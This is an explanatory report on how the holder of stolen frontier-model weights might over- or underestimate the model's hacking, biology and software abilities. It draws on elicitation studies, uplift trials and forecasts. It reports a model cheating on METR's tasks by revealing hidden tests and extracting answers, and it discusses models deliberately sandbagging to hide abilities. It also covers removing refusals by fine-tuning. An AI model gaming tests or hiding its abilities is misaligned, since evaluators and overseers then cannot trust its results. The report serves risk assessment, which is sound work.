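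The size of the gain also varies between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold on five tests outside cybersecurity. They ran each model on every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, and compared results at the usual budget and a much larger one.

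| Test | Subject | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
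| HealthBench (hard) | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These averages are rough. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems, and the gains varied widely from model to model. The software gains were small partly because the baseline token limit was already high. When AISI used a baseline of 1 million tokens instead, raising the limit to 10 million improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%.

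On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual limit is tiny, and raising it more than 600-fold barely improved results. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the automatic grader or the scaffold may have been the problem.

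### Scores that depend on knowing the right answer

The larger budgets also came with generous scoring. Models in the McFadyen study could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and on four of the five tests a run counted as a success if any answer was correct. On HealthBench, the best answer counted. These scores are an upper limit, because in real use someone has to pick out the good answer, and the operator of a stolen model would have no answer key for the jobs they cared about.

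On some tests, resubmission helped more when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three tests, McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on whether a model eventually succeeded. Models often ran out of new ideas before using all their tokens, and began to submit the same answer in different words.

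Scores on the medical test, HealthBench, improved much more with a different kind of effort. When the researchers split a fixed budget between ten separate runs instead of spending it all on one, the measured success rate rose from 50.1% to 78.4%, though this counts the best of the ten runs. They also saw models give a good answer and then replace it with a worse one, so scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results considerably. A small pilot suggested that a second model could often choose the best answer, but only on some of the tests.

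Medicine, unlike hacking, has no quick way to check which of the ten answers is good. The 78.4% figure overstates the chance that the model's next answer is good, but it is a fair guide to what a team of doctors could get by reading all ten.

No single elicitation method suits every model. On all five tests, splitting the budget between several runs helped newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. If a team is used to restarting older models frequently, testing a stolen model the same way could lower its score.

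### A 32-step attack on a practice network

Single tasks leave out much of what a real intrusion involves, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

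Someone who tested Mythos Preview only once would have had about a 70% chance of seeing it fail. The token budget mattered even more than the number of attempts, since no model AISI tested had completed the network with fewer than 30 million tokens. An operator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have seen only failures, however many runs they made. They might still have noticed the model getting far into the network, which is a reason to record partial progress as well as final success.

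AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10 attempts and about 7% to 65% for 3. On a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control technology, the earlier version of Mythos Preview never succeeded and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had cautioned that the earlier version's failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

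The two versions have the same public name, so a thief who copied the earlier one might compare it with the later one's results and waste time looking for a fault in their own set-up.

The practice networks can also make a model look stronger than it is. They have no active defenders and lack many ordinary security tools. The model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. An attack that succeeds on an operator's home-made copy of a practice network may therefore fail against a real company.

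### Cheating and the measured time horizon

In June 2026, METR obtained three very different estimates of the autonomy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of test runs. METR (2026) tested the model on its standard set of more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, to measure its time horizon at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

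METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the horizon above 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

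A tester who relied only on the automatic scores would get the highest measured capability. They might then give the model a project lasting several weeks and receive work that passed their checks without doing the job. To avoid this error, they would need to inspect what the model had done, or at least write checks that were hard to game.

Treating all cheating as failure can produce the opposite error, understating what the model can do. Taking a shortcut leaves open whether the model could have done the task honestly, and some of those attempts might have succeeded if the shortcut had been closed. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so an operator might get a different horizon by changing a few sentences. An assessment of hacking ability should still consider the cheating, since finding a hidden weakness in a test environment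 is itself a modest piece of hacking.

METR used outside evidence to choose between these interpretations. The long-term trend and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. METR also had a version of the model with fewer restrictions, access to its unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. Someone holding the weights could also read the reasoning, but they would not have the guide or OpenAI's benchmark scores unless these were public or had been stolen too.

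### Settings that match the model's training

A scaffold can also be poorly matched to how the developer trained the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which puzzled its developer.

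OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to memory. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of the game grew too long, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to summarise a long history instead of losing it. When its researchers turned on these two features, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

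The contrast was greater still for GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best scores on the benchmark's semi-private games were 62.7% with a standard scaffold, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. These scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

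In the standard scaffold, reasoning effort changed the score a lot, but more effort did not always raise it. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% on the low setting. In OpenAI's scaffold, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting. OpenAI's scaffold also cost less at maximum effort, about $17,300 compared with $26,100 for the standard one. An operator with the wrong memory settings might respond to a poor result by paying for more reasoning and still get a lower score than a better-informed team that used no reasoning.

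The 36-point gain is evidence that Astra's score depends on the test set-up, because the weights and games were the same in both tests. It doesn't show that Astra is dangerous. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that the score makes Astra a general intelligence. Solving the games requires no knowledge of viruses or computer intrusion, so nobody can infer a similar gain in either field.

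Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also cause overestimation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in OpenAI's scaffold with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. When both models used the standard scaffold, Astra's lead was about 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large. Someone who had stolen Astra and knew it only from such reports would overestimate its advance over its predecessor.

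### Further training in biology

The experiments so far left the weights unchanged, but an operator who has the weights can also train the model further. OpenAI tested how much this might reveal before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They removed the refusals from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used OpenAI's most effective internal methods to train it to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

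Even this strong effort did not uncover much greater abilities on every test. The training substantially raised scores on many biology tests, partly because the model became more capable and partly because it stopped refusing to answer. On a test that required long written answers, the released model had scored zero because it refused, while the trained version scored above the human experts. But the trained version still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

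The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a more capable OpenAI model whose weights were never public, on a test of tacit knowledge, but it scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, its average was similar to o3's. OpenAI had already judged that o3 did not reach High, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the trained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity either.

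Some other forms of effort added little. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer, but this did not improve scores on the two biology tests they tried. In cybersecurity, they briefly tried different scaffolds and training on examples, and found both minimally effective. Extra tokens similarly made little difference on HealthBench, though it covers ordinary medical questions rather than biological risk.

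Several factors limit how directly the result applies to a stolen frontier model. The gpt-oss models had already had extensive training of the same general kind, so Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements rather than a dramatic change. A thief might take a model from an earlier stage of development, with more room to improve. The study also used written tests rather than laboratory work, and a model well below the best of its time. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the testing.

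The gpt-oss study is evidence against the idea that every model has much more dangerous ability that enough effort would bring out. An operator who expected biology to show a gain like Naptime's twentyfold one would not have gotten it from gpt-oss, even after spending perhaps millions of dollars.

### Abilities that a model hides

A more troublesome possibility is that a model has an ability but doesn't show it in ordinary testing. Researchers study this by hiding an ability on purpose, so that they know what a tester should find. A *password-locked* model is trained to answer correctly when the request contains a password and incorrectly when it doesn't. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a stronger version, a *circuit-broken* model, in which training also changes the model's internal processing when the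 password is missing. This is supposed to make the ability harder to recover.

*The Elicitation Game* compared ways of recovering hidden abilities from both kinds of model without the password. On multiple-choice questions, careful prompting was enough for both, but steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, did not work. On a programming task, only further training recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden ability. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend further training wherever a tester can use it.

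*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training a model on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to unlock an ability, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model's better answers often worked too, but somewhat less reliably.

This helps the holder of stolen weights because they can train the model in ways that a customer using it over the internet often can't. It helps less in subjects where they lack expertise. A programmer can write a few good solutions or use automatic tests to decide which answers to reward, but a group with no biologist could do neither in biology.

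Nobody knows how well these results apply to a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of testers tried to find models that were deliberately underperforming. The paper warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals or reasoning they developed themselves. The exercise used only ten models and one team, too few to estimate how often such a search would succeed.

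### Which gaps an outsider could close

A competent outsider could close many of the gaps in cybersecurity and software with public tools. Glazunov and Brand published the design of Naptime, and far better coding agents are available now than in 2024. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that AI agents have made offensive skills much more available to people without special expertise. Longer runs take money and time, but no secret knowledge. An operator can raise the budget in stages and see whether the success rate is still rising. If it is, the current score understates what the model can do. If it has stopped rising, the model may be near its limit, or the scaffold may be limiting its performance.

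The memory settings that greatly changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores are also public. OpenAI recommends them to its customers, and ARC Prize publishes its testing code. A careful reader testing a released model could therefore avoid using the wrong settings within days. The thief of an unreleased model would have to guess whether its developer had trained it to work with the same settings. They would probably start with the previous model's settings. This is sensible, but it could hide much of the new model's ability if the developer had changed its methods.

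Many outsiders can also remove a model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Training a model to be as capable as possible is much harder. OpenAI's team had its own training system, specialised data and a large computing budget. The team says a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data.

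Public tools help least with deciding whether a result is real. METR needed people who could recognise cheating, and it used scores from OpenAI to check whether its estimate was plausible. AISI's tests depend on private tasks and on human experts, whose completion times provide a scale for the results. An outsider can build substitutes for software tasks because it is possible to check whether a program runs, although the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows how easily a simple check can go wrong. Substitutes are much weaker in biology. Even if an operator gives the model more time, asks it the same question a hundred times and trains away its refusals, they may still need a virologist to identify the right answer.

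## Trials of what users gain and what they think they gain

Skilled testers ran the elicitation experiments, but a stolen model could reach people with no special training. Their results would depend partly on how well they ask questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. Researchers can account for these skills with a *randomised trial*, in which they randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and then compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be chance measures uplift.

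If the uplift is small, either the model couldn't help much or the users failed to get the help it could give. The difference matters to anyone running a stolen model, because in the second case the model has abilities they haven't found. Researchers can sometimes tell which happened by testing the model without the users or by reading the users' prompts.

### A hacking trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND carried out for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps forming a complete attack. Some were novices and others were technical users, a few with a cybersecurity background. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5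 Pro.

AI made little measurable difference to how many people finished a chain. Most of the estimated gains were too small to distinguish from chance, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gain more as "limited".

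A task that nearly everyone fails is a poor measure of uplift. With about 78 people in each group, an increase in the success rate from 1% to 3% would mean one or two extra successes, too few to distinguish from chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that these chatbots did not turn most novices into capable attackers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, and did not make them better at every later step. Novices solved challenges 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these figures exclude everyone who failed, and the differences were not statistically significant. An operator who saw a beginner make early progress with a stolen model might easily overestimate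 how well the beginner would do later.

Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. A thief who had trained the refusals out of a stolen model would avoid this delay, so the trial probably understates what the same people could have done with unrestricted versions of the same models. It is unclear by how much, because the trial had no group with an unrestricted model. The refusals may mainly have slowed participants down, since nearly all those who met none also failed the harder chains, although some of them may have met none because they gave up early.

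A model that doesn't refuse harmful requests may still lack the skill to carry them out. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, worked with AISI to evaluate the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack systems. But it did much worse than the leading American models. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step practice network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Someone who stole one of those American models and removed its refusals would have a model that attempts the same tasks with more skill.

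The RAND trial went out of date within months. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people with chatbots in the trial had mostly failed the harder ones after as long as eight hours. The prompts for Claude Code contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to get around hung processes.

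The models were newer, and the software now carried out the attack itself instead of advising a person, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. At least one model also had an easier task because it built on a break-in that a different model had left behind, and the targets had no defenders. Even so, based on trials of novices with chatbots, most of these attacks would have seemed beyond a beginner, which was no longer true by April 2026. In software, trials of people using a chatbot can seriously underestimate what the same people could do with an agent.

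### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory work usually still needs a person's hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help with it. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory skills.

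All participants could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran as a stolen model would, without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) succeeded. This difference of one person is no evidence that the models hindered people, and little evidence that they were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

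The separate tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. Across all the tasks, people with models tended to get further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

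Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, and the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, but the interval ranges from about a quarter less success to more than two and a half times as much. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

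The models were part of the problem. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but assembling DNA required them to analyse sequences and recommend fragments and reagents, which they often got wrong. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to submit a correct one. A novice who judged the model by its fluency would have overrated it on this task and found out only when the experiment failed.

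Users may also have failed to get the models to do all they could. Up to 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, although some of the work depended on judging the health of cells by eye. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier use was not clearly associated with more success in cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial link. The participants had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, and Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more skill than this gave them.

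Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the users' disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't.

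These opinions suggest that an operator may overrate a model's help in the laboratory before using it and grow more sceptical with experience, perhaps too sceptical. The average gain on the cell culture task in the trial was about six days, but a participant who finished that much sooner had no way of knowing it, because they never did the task without a model.

### When the model alone does better

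The gains were larger on written and computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using models and working without them. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, each did the coding tasks either only with models or only without them.

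Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", but the figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Their adjusted estimates of accuracy rise from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large gain, at roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the novices' average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, above the experts' 0.222. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes.

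The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 0.492, while novices who could question several models for up to 90 minutes scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, the scores were 0.605 for the models alone and 0.422 for novices using them. To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one a plain prompt without worked examples.

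This is direct evidence that users can under-elicit a model, though the novices didn't trail the models on every test. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 0.413 and the models alone averaged 0.411. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211, although a few participants had found some of the questions online. Comparing the novices with the best model for each test is also a little unfair to them, because they didn't know in advance which model that would be. The written results come from only ten people.

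The novices' notes show that most tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which implies that some participants had replaced correct answers with their own wrong ones. Always deferring would not be safe either. One participant noticed that Claude's answer allowed the use of water in a procedure, while Gemini's included a warning that water could make the cells come loose. To decide when to defer, novices need to know which kinds of question the model answers better than they do, and a developer's elicitation results contain much of that information.

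Users also misjudged where the help came from. They most often said that explaining concepts was the most useful thing a model did, and only 12% named error detection. But in the researchers' analysis, correcting major errors was among the things that increased most when people had models, while independent explanation barely changed. The analysis relied on automatic coding of written answers, which is weak evidence about what caused the higher scores. If it is right, an operator who asked a team what a stolen model was good for could get a misleading answer from people who had benefited from it.

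The same participants were overconfident. Those with models left some of the models' ability unused, yet they reported higher confidence at every stage than those without, and their ratings clustered near the maximum. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored about 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.35 for equally sure people without a model. Having a model made people's judgement more accurate at the same stated confidence, but it also led them to claim certainty more often.

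One long virology task showed no benefit from using models. Novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference well within chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it was the main thing a model could have helped with. If so, a group that already has the right documents may gain less from a stolen model than one starting without them.

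Refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle. Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. The figure is weaker evidence than that wording suggests, because it counts everyone whose notes gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The automatic coding of the notes was also not very reliable, since it found model refusals for 22.1% of participants in the condition without models. Removing refusals would probably have changed these results less than the hacking results.

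Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be making expertise and tacit knowledge less of a barrier to biological weapons. Their evidence supports this for work done on a computer. The laboratory trial used many of the same models and found a much smaller gain, so it remains doubtful that better written answers lead to working experiments. An operator who tested a stolen model on biology questions and assumed a similar gain in the laboratory would probably overrate the model.

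### Developers who felt faster

Even experts can misjudge how much an AI tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 developers. The developers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually made the tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

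A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developer believed it had taken about 80. The developers knew their field and could quickly check whether each task was done by running their code, but they couldn't see how long it would have taken without AI. Months of practice hardly changed their estimates. The operator of a stolen model would have the same trouble unless someone tried the work both with and without the model.

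The finding concerns how useful the tools were to these developers, not the limit of what the models could do. An AI tool can be capable of a task and still slow down an expert who has to explain the task and correct the result, so the slowdown doesn't show that the models couldn't program.

The slowdown also may not have persisted. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) gave raw results that lean towards a gain, with tasks taking 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because people have become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one never completed any task that required working without it.

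METR thinks the true gain is likely to be larger than the raw figures, because the missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most. Developers who now feel faster may well be right that they are, but it remains unknown whether they are right about how much. The experiment that could settle this has become harder to run because people are so confident in the tools.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed a larger group of 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, which raises speed more than value. An operator who asked a team how much time the stolen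 model saved would probably hear a bigger number than the project's progress justified.

METR doubted most of the largest claims. It reviewed in detail the seven respondents who gave answers of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about two more, thought one did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, and lacked the information to judge the rest. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented in the survey.

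METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate, although it may also have made them too cautious. Either way, knowing a measured result seems to have affected how they judged their own gains. Someone with only a model's weights would have no such result for that model unless they ran the comparison themselves.

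### Asking the model

An operator could also ask the model whether it can do a job. Asking takes little effort, and the answer could draw on information the operator lacks. But a model learns largely from text written before it existed, so it may describe the abilities of earlier models instead of its own. Its answer also can't account for how much a better scaffold would improve its performance. A confident "no" is therefore not a good reason to stop testing.

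A model's confident "yes" is no safer to trust. In Wan and colleagues' office tasks, the model seldom reported that it was stuck, and models have also falsely claimed success to attackers in real operations. Those reports came after the work was done, and a model could be better or worse at predicting its success beforehand. Zhang and colleagues reported their participants' confidence but not the models', so their trial can't show whether the novices would have done better to trust a model's own estimate.

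The holder of the weights can test how well the model predicts its own success on some kinds of task. They could ask the model for its chance of success on each of 50 programming jobs, run each job several times and compare the predictions with the results. If it succeeded in about 70% of its attempts at jobs to which it had given a 70% chance, its estimates would be useful for similar work. The same check would be slow and expensive in a laboratory, where reliable predictions would save the most effort. Good predictions about programming would not show that the model was equally reliable about biology. Further training to remove refusals could also change the model's predictions, so the holder would have to repeat the check afterwards.

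### Older models and paid volunteers

The main limit on all this evidence is that nearly all the models in the hacking and biology trials date from 2025 and are considerably weaker than the best models of autumn 2026. The Claude Code results suggest that findings about hacking can quickly become outdated. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer tools make fewer mistakes in analysing DNA sequences and future users may be better at getting help. A novice with a stolen 2026 model could gain by more than a factor of 1.42 in the laboratory, but nobody has measured how much more.

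The participants were also not motivated attackers. Most of those in the biology trials received an hourly wage, and Hong and colleagues barred theirs from studying outside the sessions or asking anyone for help. An extremist group could work for a year and look for a member with laboratory experience. But Hong and colleagues also made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks, which participants did not have to combine into one process. A real group would have to do all of this itself, including combining the tasks, and might fail before the model's advice mattered.

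Participants in the biology trials could also switch between models from three companies through polished interfaces and compare the answers, an advantage that a thief might lack. A group with one stolen model would have to build its own interface and pay for access to other models, whose developers could see its questions. Without other models' answers to compare, the group might miss errors that the participants caught.

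The trials are most relevant to small criminal or extremist groups that get a model second-hand. The technical participants in the RAND trial were a little closer to a professional team, but none of the trials tested a state programme with its own virologists, exploit developers and engineers to build scaffolds. Such a team would probably get more from the same model than these volunteers did, but it could still misjudge how much the model was helping, as the developers in Becker and colleagues' trial did.

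## Audits and forecasts of how outsiders judge AI capability

Most of the volunteers in these trials were novices, so a well-staffed operator may not make the same mistakes. Two groups are better informed: academics who test AI models in their own fields, and specialists who forecast what models will be able to do. Like a thief, they usually work without the developer's full record, and they publish their tests and predictions, so others can check them. They have mostly underestimated how well models would do on tests, but they overestimated models in a laboratory trial.

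### Old models in new papers

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They included 18,574 of the 112,303 candidates published between January 2022 and April 2026. Where they could, they compared the most capable model in each paper with the best model available to the public at the time of the test. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (59 in Epoch AI's current version) into a single number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

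The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most researchers don't report when they ran their tests, and in those cases Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points, and at least a quarter had no gap.

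Slow publication may explain much of the difference. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a delay of one year instead of 180 days, the overall median fell to 3.83 points. Researchers who report their dates may also choose their models more carefully. The gap grew by about four points a year under the main assumption, and it was still positive and growing under every other delay Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

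The audit doesn't establish that academics underrate AI. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a paper isn't necessarily wrong because it tested a model behind the frontier. They didn't rerun any of the tests with a better model, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They had also predicted that papers with negative conclusions would have tested models further behind the best. The prediction failed: the difference between negative and positive papers was −0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. If old models were the main reason for pessimistic papers, one would expect some sign of it in this comparison.

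### Settings that researchers don't report

The age of the models in these papers doesn't affect a thief's own tests, which use the stolen frontier model, but it could influence what the thief expects. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A thief who read that AI fails at some laboratory task might not test the stolen model on it, even though the paper had tested a much weaker model.

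The findings on test set-up are more relevant to an operator. Of 524 full texts on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% say whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools say whether the model had tools, and 1.18% report every setting that applied. Gringras and Salahshoor could get usable full texts for only about a quarter of the papers, and these were not a random sample.

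Some of the researchers who didn't report their settings may still have used a strong set-up. Others may have wanted to know how a free chatbot performs for an ordinary doctor or student, in which case the ordinary settings were the right ones. The audit is therefore weak evidence that a motivated operator would under-elicit a stolen model, though it is better evidence that many competent researchers don't treat the settings as part of the result.

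To illustrate how such omissions might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor apply nine downgrades to a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark, reducing it to 9.9%. This drop is not a reliable estimate of what a thief would miss, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured steps also replace the model with an older one. An operator who kept the same weights throughout would presumably lose less.

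### Forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and from *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, and compares them with what happens. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progress on four measures, including mathematics and general knowledge tests, surprised both groups. On average, the experts had given the eventual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

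The participants were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected the hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys show that experts still underestimate how well AI will do on tests. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the outcome for the forecast can't be below 33%.

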